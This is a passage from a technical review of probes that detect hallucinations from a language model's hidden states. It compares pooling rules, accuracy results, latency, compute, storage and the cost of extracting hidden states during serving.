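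Mean pooling over T tokens divides each token's contribution to the gradient by T. Feature-wise max pooling passes a feature's whole gradient through the one token where that feature is highest. If at most s tokens are informative for any feature, the squared gradient is larger under max pooling than under mean pooling by a factor of at least a constant times (T/s)². With T = 500 and s = 5, (T/s)² is 10,000.

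This result depends on strong assumptions. It covers only hallucinated responses, compares the two rules at identical weights, and requires every uninformative token to have a feature value of exactly zero. The margin formula describes one response after a step taken for that response alone, but real training adjusts one set of weights for all responses together. Fujikawa and Sato acknowledge this and don't claim to have proved that max pooling trains faster.

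Another reason for doubt is that both detectors were trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. If mean pooling shrank all gradients by a similar factor, Adam would largely compensate.

The assumption of exact zeros also removes the most obvious way for mean pooling to lose accuracy. If ordinary tokens contributed nothing, averaging would shrink the evidence without adding noise. A hallucinated response would still score above a correct response with no evidence, so AUC wouldn't fall. The mean failed in the eight-token example because the ordinary tokens of one correct response scored 0.25. The experiments support feature-wise max pooling better than the theorem does.

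### Results on long responses

Pooling makes a larger difference in long text. Fujikawa and Sato tested the same detectors on LongFact with limits of 256 and 1,024 generated tokens, using the layers they had selected at the shorter limit for both. Each cell gives the AUC at 256 tokens, then at 1,024.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.648 / 0.748 | 0.619 / 0.669 | 0.655 / 0.720 |
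| HaMI | 0.683 / 0.818 | 0.672 / 0.716 | 0.730 / 0.783 |
| Mean pooling | 0.768 / 0.851 | 0.669 / 0.728 | 0.753 / 0.742 |
| Feature-wise max pooling | 0.781 / 0.861 | 0.750 / 0.849 | 0.781 / 0.788 |

Every pooling detector beat the last-token probe in all six conditions, and feature-wise max pooling was always the best. At the longer limit, its lead over mean pooling was 1.0 point for the 8B model, 12.1 for Mistral-Nemo and 4.6 for the 70B model. Consistency weighting helped HaMI a lot on short answers but changed its LongFact AUC by less than one point. Two long responses rarely agree on everything, so P may be a weak indicator of whether either is correct.

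Dilution could explain why the lead over mean pooling varies so much. At the longer limit, 89% of the 8B model's test responses counted as hallucinated, compared with 10% for Mistral-Nemo and 5% for the 70B model. If the 8B model makes errors throughout its responses, averaging should dilute the signal little. Its responses also averaged about 390 tokens, while the other two models' averaged more than 900. But the models differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

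The labels are the main weakness of these results. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini judged whole responses without looking anything up. Its labels matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers, but that test used short answers with references.

The labels are also suspicious. From the shorter limit to the longer one, the share of test responses labeled as hallucinated fell from 20% to 10% for Mistral-Nemo and from 13% to 5% for the 70B model, even though a response four times as long makes more claims and should contain an error more often. The longer prompt may have led the models to write safer material, but GPT-5 mini probably also missed errors. If so, a detector could get a high AUC by learning which errors GPT-5 mini flags.

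The small number of hallucinated responses adds to the uncertainty. At the longer limit, the training data contained only 69 hallucinated responses for Mistral-Nemo and 35 for the 70B model, while the detector has more than a million weights. The 70B test set contained 75. By the usual approximation, an AUC near 0.79 has a standard error of about three points with that many, so the 0.5-point lead over HaMI could easily be chance and the 4.6-point lead over mean pooling is weak evidence. Mistral-Nemo's 12.1-point lead is too large to attribute to sampling error, but it could still be misleading if the labels favour one pooling rule.

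### When the last token beats the mean

Wang and colleagues write that mean pooling works less well than the last token in models with causal attention, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. They cite two papers on text embedding, where a model converts a passage into one vector for search or comparison. Their own experiments on token position compare two single positions and don't include mean pooling.

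Fujikawa and Sato's results mostly contradict the claim for hallucination detection. Mean pooling beat the last-token probe in 14 of 18 comparisons: all six on LongFact and all eight short-answer comparisons with the two smaller models. The last-token probe did better on all four short-answer question sets with the 70B model, by 0.1 to 2.3 points.

Mean pooling's lead doesn't seem to come from the small network used with it. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is also a small network, but it reads one fixed position, and mean pooling beat it in 15 of the 18 comparisons.

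Under causal attention, early hidden states lack information about the rest of the response. Averaging them with the late states dilutes that information but does not remove it. The causal-attention argument against mean pooling may still hold for embedding models, because builders often fine-tune them so that the final token summarises the passage. A frozen text-generating model has not been trained to do this.

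Answer length alone doesn't determine which pooling rule works better. The 70B model's short answers averaged 25 to 35 tokens, compared with 6 to 19 for the other models, so averaging would dilute the important words more. A larger model might also carry more information about the answer forward to the end of the sentence. On LongFact, dilution should be much worse, but the mean still beat the last token with the same model, probably because a single state at the end of 900 tokens retains too little about details near the start.

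Someone building a probe on a frozen model for short, complete sentences has reason to test the last token against the mean. For longer text, the mean is the better default of the two. The choice between them matters less if feature-wise max pooling is available, since it beat the last-token probe in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

### Attention pooling over tokens

Attention pooling can learn to behave like the mean, the maximum or something between them. Fujikawa and Sato didn't include it, but *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares it with the last token and the mean on one Llama model, for detecting deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy. The best rule depended on the behaviour and the data, so the study doesn't support using one rule everywhere. None of these behaviours is hallucination, so the results don't establish which rule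 a hallucination probe should use.

In the study's high-stakes training examples, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers identical in both classes. These diluted the pooled signal, so the study removed them before pooling. The same problem applies to any average over tokens, and builders of hallucination probes can likewise remove markers and prompt text that appear in every example.

Attention pooling may transfer poorly to new data. Suresh and colleagues compared attention pooling over tokens with CLAP, which reads one token and attends over layers, and reported that CLAP did better on data unlike the training set. One possible explanation is that attention pooling learns which tokens to weight as well as which features signal a hallucination. A query vector trained on one-sentence answers might give most weight to the words just before the full stop, which would work poorly on a biography.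 But the comparison changes the layers as well as the tokens, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention over tokens. Training mean and attention pooling at the same layer and testing both on a new dataset would be more informative.

### Pooling over reasoning steps

A worked solution has a natural unit between the token and the whole response, which is the step. A builder can average the token scores within each step and then take the highest step score:

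r(i) = mean of p(t) over the tokens in step i

response score = highest r(i)

In a solution with ten steps of 50 tokens, if one wrong step averages 0.60 and the others average 0.20, the mean over all tokens is 0.24, but the highest step score is 0.60. A chance spike of 0.95 on one token raises its step's average only from 0.20 to 0.215. Taking the maximum over ten step scores instead of 500 token scores should also reduce false alarms in long solutions. However, a single wrong digit has no more effect than a chance spike, so averaging within steps suits errors that raise the scores of many tokens in the step.

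Taking the highest step score also assumes that an error anywhere makes the response wrong. This is reasonable if the label asks whether every step is valid, but not if it asks only whether the final answer is right, because a model can correct itself. One alternative is a running score in which recent steps count more:

R(i) = 0.5·R(i−1) + 0.5·r(i)

If five steps score 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the running score starts at 0.2, it rises to 0.50 at the third step and falls to 0.275 by the fifth, while the maximum stays at 0.8. The running score is better if the model made a mistake in the third step and corrected it in the fourth. If the model didn't correct it, the later steps may follow correctly from a wrong number and score low, so the running score falls even though the final answer is wrong.

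## Delay, compute and memory

Running a probe involves a delay before a score is available, arithmetic for each token, and hidden states that the system has to store or move. The delay depends mostly on the token position and the pooling rule. Almost any probe needs very little arithmetic, but copying hidden states out of the GPU can slow a model down noticeably.

### When a score becomes available

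Suppose a 32-layer model takes 20 ms per token, within the 5–50 ms that *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives as typical. If all layers take equally long, the hidden state is ready after 8.75 ms at layer 14 and after 20 ms at layer 32, so reading the earlier layer saves about 11 ms. The table compares this saving with the delay from waiting for more text.

| Choice | Added delay |
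|---|---|
| Layer 32 instead of layer 14 | 11 ms |
| Last token of a five-token entity instead of the first | 80 ms |
| Last token of a 13-token entity instead of the first | 240 ms |
| End of a 25-token sentence instead of its first token | 480 ms |
| End of a 500-token response instead of its first token | 10 s |

Even moving the probe from the last layer to the first saves less time than reading one token earlier. Changing the token position or the pooling rule can therefore speed up alarms more than changing the layer, so the layer is best chosen for accuracy.

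The delay matters most if the system hides text until the probe has checked it. Holding back the newest five tokens makes the text appear 100 ms late, however long the response is, because the model keeps writing in the meantime. A system that waits for the complete response shows nothing for 10 seconds. Obeso and colleagues chose to label entities partly because a system that checks whole claims has to wait for complete sentences.

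A detector that reads only the question adds almost no delay. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest running theirs while the model begins its answer, so the user waits no longer than usual if the question seems safe. If the system switches to a stronger model, it loses less time than it takes to generate one token.

Reading the last generated token's hidden states can take an extra step. When a response reaches its length limit, the model picks the last token and stops before computing that token's hidden states. *STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling the values that language models express, runs the model for one more token and discards the output. If the response finishes with an end marker, the token before the marker needs no extra step, because the model already processed it to produce the marker.

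### Pooling while the model writes

Most pooling rules can run as the text appears, because the system can update a small summary after each token and discard the hidden state.

| Rule | Stored between tokens |
|---|---|
| Maximum score | one number |
| Mean score | a sum and a count |
| Top-k with k fixed at 5 | five scores |
| Top-k with k at 10% of the tokens | every score so far |
| Feature-wise max pooling with 256 features | 256 numbers |
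| Attention pooling with a linear probe | two sums |

Attention pooling might seem to need the finished response, because each weight is a share of a total over all the tokens. But the system can keep the total and the weighted sum separately. With s(t) = w·h(t) + b for the probe's total at token t before the sigmoid, it updates

Z ← Z + exp(q·h(t))

N ← N + exp(q·h(t)) · s(t)

and the score so far is sigmoid(N/Z). Suppose three tokens have q·h values of 0, 0 and 2, and totals of −2, −1 and 2. After two tokens, Z is 2 and N is −3, so the score is 0.18. The third token adds 7.39 to Z and 14.78 to N, which raises the score to 0.78. Pooling all three tokens at the end would give the same result.

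Pooling rules differ in whether an early alarm is final. A running maximum never falls, so if it crosses the alarm threshold at token 100 of 500, waiting another 8 seconds for the rest of the response won't change the verdict. A running mean can cross the threshold and then fall below it again. The score from feature-wise max pooling can too, because any feature with a negative weight lowers the score as it rises. No rule can clear a response early, since the error may be in the last sentence.

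Some methods can run only after the reply is finished. One uses a second model to extract the exact answer tokens. Copying out a five-token answer at 20 ms per token would add at least 100 ms, or 500 ms if it takes five tries. That delay may be acceptable for a one-sentence reply, where the user hasn't waited long. Weighting by answer consistency requires several complete answers to the same question.

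Sentence-level pooling may also involve a wait. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat each sentence of a worked solution as one step and average its hidden states, giving later tokens more weight. In a sentence of L tokens, the weight of token n is proportional to

exp((n − 1)/(L − 1))

The last token therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The system can't calculate these weights until it knows L, so each score must wait until the sentence ends. Weights that depended only on the distance from the newest token would avoid the delay. But the rule's AUC for detecting wrong steps was about 3 to 6 points higher than that of averaging all the text so far, and half a second is a short wait in a solution that takes many sentences.

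### Arithmetic per token

A linear probe on 4,096 numbers does one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 8,000 operations. A model with 8 billion parameters does about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion. The probe therefore adds about one operation for every two million the model does.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives approximate formulas for several kinds of monitor, where H is the size of the hidden state, L the number of tokens and P the number of parameters in a separate monitoring model. The table shows their values for a 500-token response with H = 4,096 and P = 8 billion.

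| Monitor | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 2H | 8,192 |
| Probe on the mean hidden state | LH + 2H | 2.1 million |
| Rolling probe | 2LH + 2L | 4.1 million |
| Attention pooling | 4LH + 5L | 8.2 million |
| Separate model that reads the text | 2PL | 8 trillion |

The model uses about 8 trillion operations to write the response. Attention pooling takes a thousand times as many operations as a last-token probe, but still only a millionth of the number needed to write the response. Larger detectors also add little compute. Computing 256 learned features takes about 2.1 million operations per token, or 0.013% of what the model itself uses.

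These savings depend on reusing hidden states the model has already computed. If the probe reads a different model, as the grounding probes of Rathmayr and colleagues do, that model has to process the whole text first. Because it handles all the tokens at once, it can process a finished text faster than it could write it, but the amount of arithmetic is about the same. A probe used this way takes about as much compute as any other monitor the size of that model.

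Bhatnagar and colleagues say their detector adds less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate a single token. They give no timings, and the sizes of their detectors only partly support the claim. The detectors have 3 to 37 million parameters, so running one once takes 0.04% to 0.5% of the computation a 7-billion-parameter model needs for one token. The transformer version has to process every token of the question, so a 20-token question takes 1% to 9% of the computation for generating one token. The overhead is still small in practice, because the detector runs only once and the language model has to process the same 20 tokens itself.

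### Storing hidden states

At 16 bits per number, one hidden state takes 8 KB. Keeping all 32 layers takes 256 KB per token, so a 500-token response takes 4 MB for one layer and 128 MB for all of them. Published figures match this arithmetic. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports 24 MB for 96 tokens at 32 layers. The figure from vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, is 268 MB for about 8,000 tokens at four layers.

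Storage matters most during training, when a builder may want to compare layers and pooling rules on the same saved states. For 10,000 responses of 500 tokens each, the choices make a large difference:

| Saved states | Size |
|---|---|
| Last token, one layer | 82 MB |
| Last token, all 32 layers | 2.6 GB |
| All tokens, one layer | 41 GB |
| All tokens, all 32 layers | 1.3 TB |

The states from a full layer sweep are therefore easy to store for a last-token probe but hard to store for a probe that pools over long text. One remedy is to pool during generation and save only the result, but this works only if nothing has to be learned before pooling. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) stored about 3 TB, most of it hidden states and data derived from them. It reports that saving the states was the main computational burden and "slowed generation substantially".

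A live probe doesn't need to store every token's hidden state. *STONIC* averages hidden states inside vLLM as the model generates text, so its CPU memory use doesn't grow with the length of the response. Attaching probes to the main model can also use less GPU memory than running a separate one. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with safety probes used 6.5–7.0 GB, compared with 8.0–22.8 GB when a separate model screened the prompts.

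### Measured probe speeds

Fujikawa and Sato timed their detectors on one A100 GPU, scoring one short answer at a time from hidden states they had already extracted. The table gives the average number of responses per second over four question sets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 7,526 | 7,401 | 7,102 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 4,753 | 4,748 | 4,558 |
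| HaMI | 3,802 | 3,095 | 2,327 |
| HaMI with weighting by answer consistency | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Mean pooling | 5,085 | 4,167 | 2,586 |
| Feature-wise max pooling | 5,273 | 4,181 | 2,564 |

Feature-wise max pooling takes 0.2 to 0.4 ms per response, about the same as mean pooling. The last-token probe takes about 0.13 ms, so pooling adds less than 0.3 ms. Consistency weighting takes about 4 to 11 seconds per response, depending on the question set (0.09 to 0.28 responses per second). Almost all of that time is spent sampling extra answers and having another model compare their meanings. None of these figures include generating the original answer, and pooling over long text would take longer.

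These times are much longer than the arithmetic requires. An A100 can do 8,000 operations in far less than a microsecond, yet the last-token probe takes 130 microseconds. Most of that is probably the fixed overhead of starting work on the GPU. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports timings that support this explanation, for a linear probe that reads every layer at the last prompt token to predict whether the model needs a tool. Reading the states and running the probe took 0.38 ms for a small Qwen3 model. It took 0.69 ms, less than twice as long, for Llama-3.3-70B, whose probe had 11 times as many inputs.

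A fixed delay of this size is negligible if it occurs once per response, but less so if it occurs at every token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same operation took 0.35 ms. Repeating it at every token would add 1.8% to a 20 ms generation step and 7% to a 5 ms step, unless the builder made the probe part of the model's sequence of GPU operations.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation* also times both hallucination probes and generation. Four probes took between 1.6 and 6.7 ms for a single response, while a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 4.33 seconds to generate it. The probes themselves clearly add little delay, but the comparison has no run without hidden-state extraction, so the 4.33 seconds could include extraction time.

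### Extracting hidden states in serving software

Serving software is fast partly because the GPU repeats a prepared sequence of operations with little involvement from the CPU. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, explain how reading hidden states can interfere with this. The usual method is a hook, which is Python code that runs when the model reaches a certain point. It makes the GPU wait for the CPU and can force the software onto a slower path. The states are then copied from the GPU to the CPU, and if the model produces them faster than the link can carry them, they accumulate in GPU memory and eventually block the model.

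DMI-Lib first copies the states to a separate area of GPU memory, then moves them to the CPU in the background. Its reported overhead is 0.4–6.8% when processing batches offline and about 6% on average when serving users. That is much less than the overhead of the other extraction tools tested, but still far more than the probe's share of the arithmetic.

ProjectDMX's benchmark *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* measures how much extraction slows Qwen3-4B's prompt processing on one A100, and shows that the choice of extraction method matters.

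| Prompts processed together | vLLM's own extraction | DMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 32 | 41.7% | 2.7% |

At the largest batch size, vLLM's extraction cuts throughput by over 40%, even though the benchmark leaves out saving the states to disk. This is DMI's own benchmark, so an independent repeat would be useful. It also covers only prompt processing, which is much faster than generation. A model serving 32 users at 20 ms per token generates 1,600 tokens per second, while Qwen3-4B with DMI processed about 24,000 prompt tokens per second. Copying the states should therefore use less of the link's bandwidth during generation, though interruptions by the CPU could still slow each step.

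vLLM's extraction wasn't designed for live probes anyway. The documentation, vLLM's *extract hidden states*, recommends it for training other models and for offline analysis. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, the documented version saves states only for prompt tokens. That would be enough for a probe on the last prompt token, but not for one that scores the answer.

Running the probe on the GPU and exporting only its score avoids most of the copying. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing 1,600 tokens per second, exporting one 32-bit score per token instead of the activations from all 32 layers reduces the data transferred from about 420 MB per second to about 6 KB per second.

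The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group, 2026) describes a probe that scores each token for both safety and hallucination. The probe reads three layers and runs inside the serving software. In Ant Group's tests, which used prompts of 8,192 tokens, responses of 1,024 tokens and between 1 and 32 simultaneous requests, the probe added 0.18–0.47% to the time per token, or less than 0.1 ms on a 20 ms step. When the probe also read the prompt, the average delay before the first token rose by 0.9–2.3%, although several of these increases were smaller than the variation between runs.

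These measurements come from the developer and cover only one model, but they are the most relevant to a live hallucination probe because they include generation, extraction and scoring together. They also suggest that reading a few layers is practical. Ant Group stopped at three layers because using eight raised hallucination AUC by only 0.25 points and made the probe larger and slower.

Which signal a probe reads can matter more than how many layers it reads. Yu and colleagues found that reading from most points in a small Qwen3 model left its output exactly the same, but reading attention weights required changing the attention code. Fast attention routines never store the full set of attention weights, which ICR Probe needs at every layer. Although ICR Probe's classifier is tiny, the method would therefore be harder to run with these routines than a probe on the residual stream.
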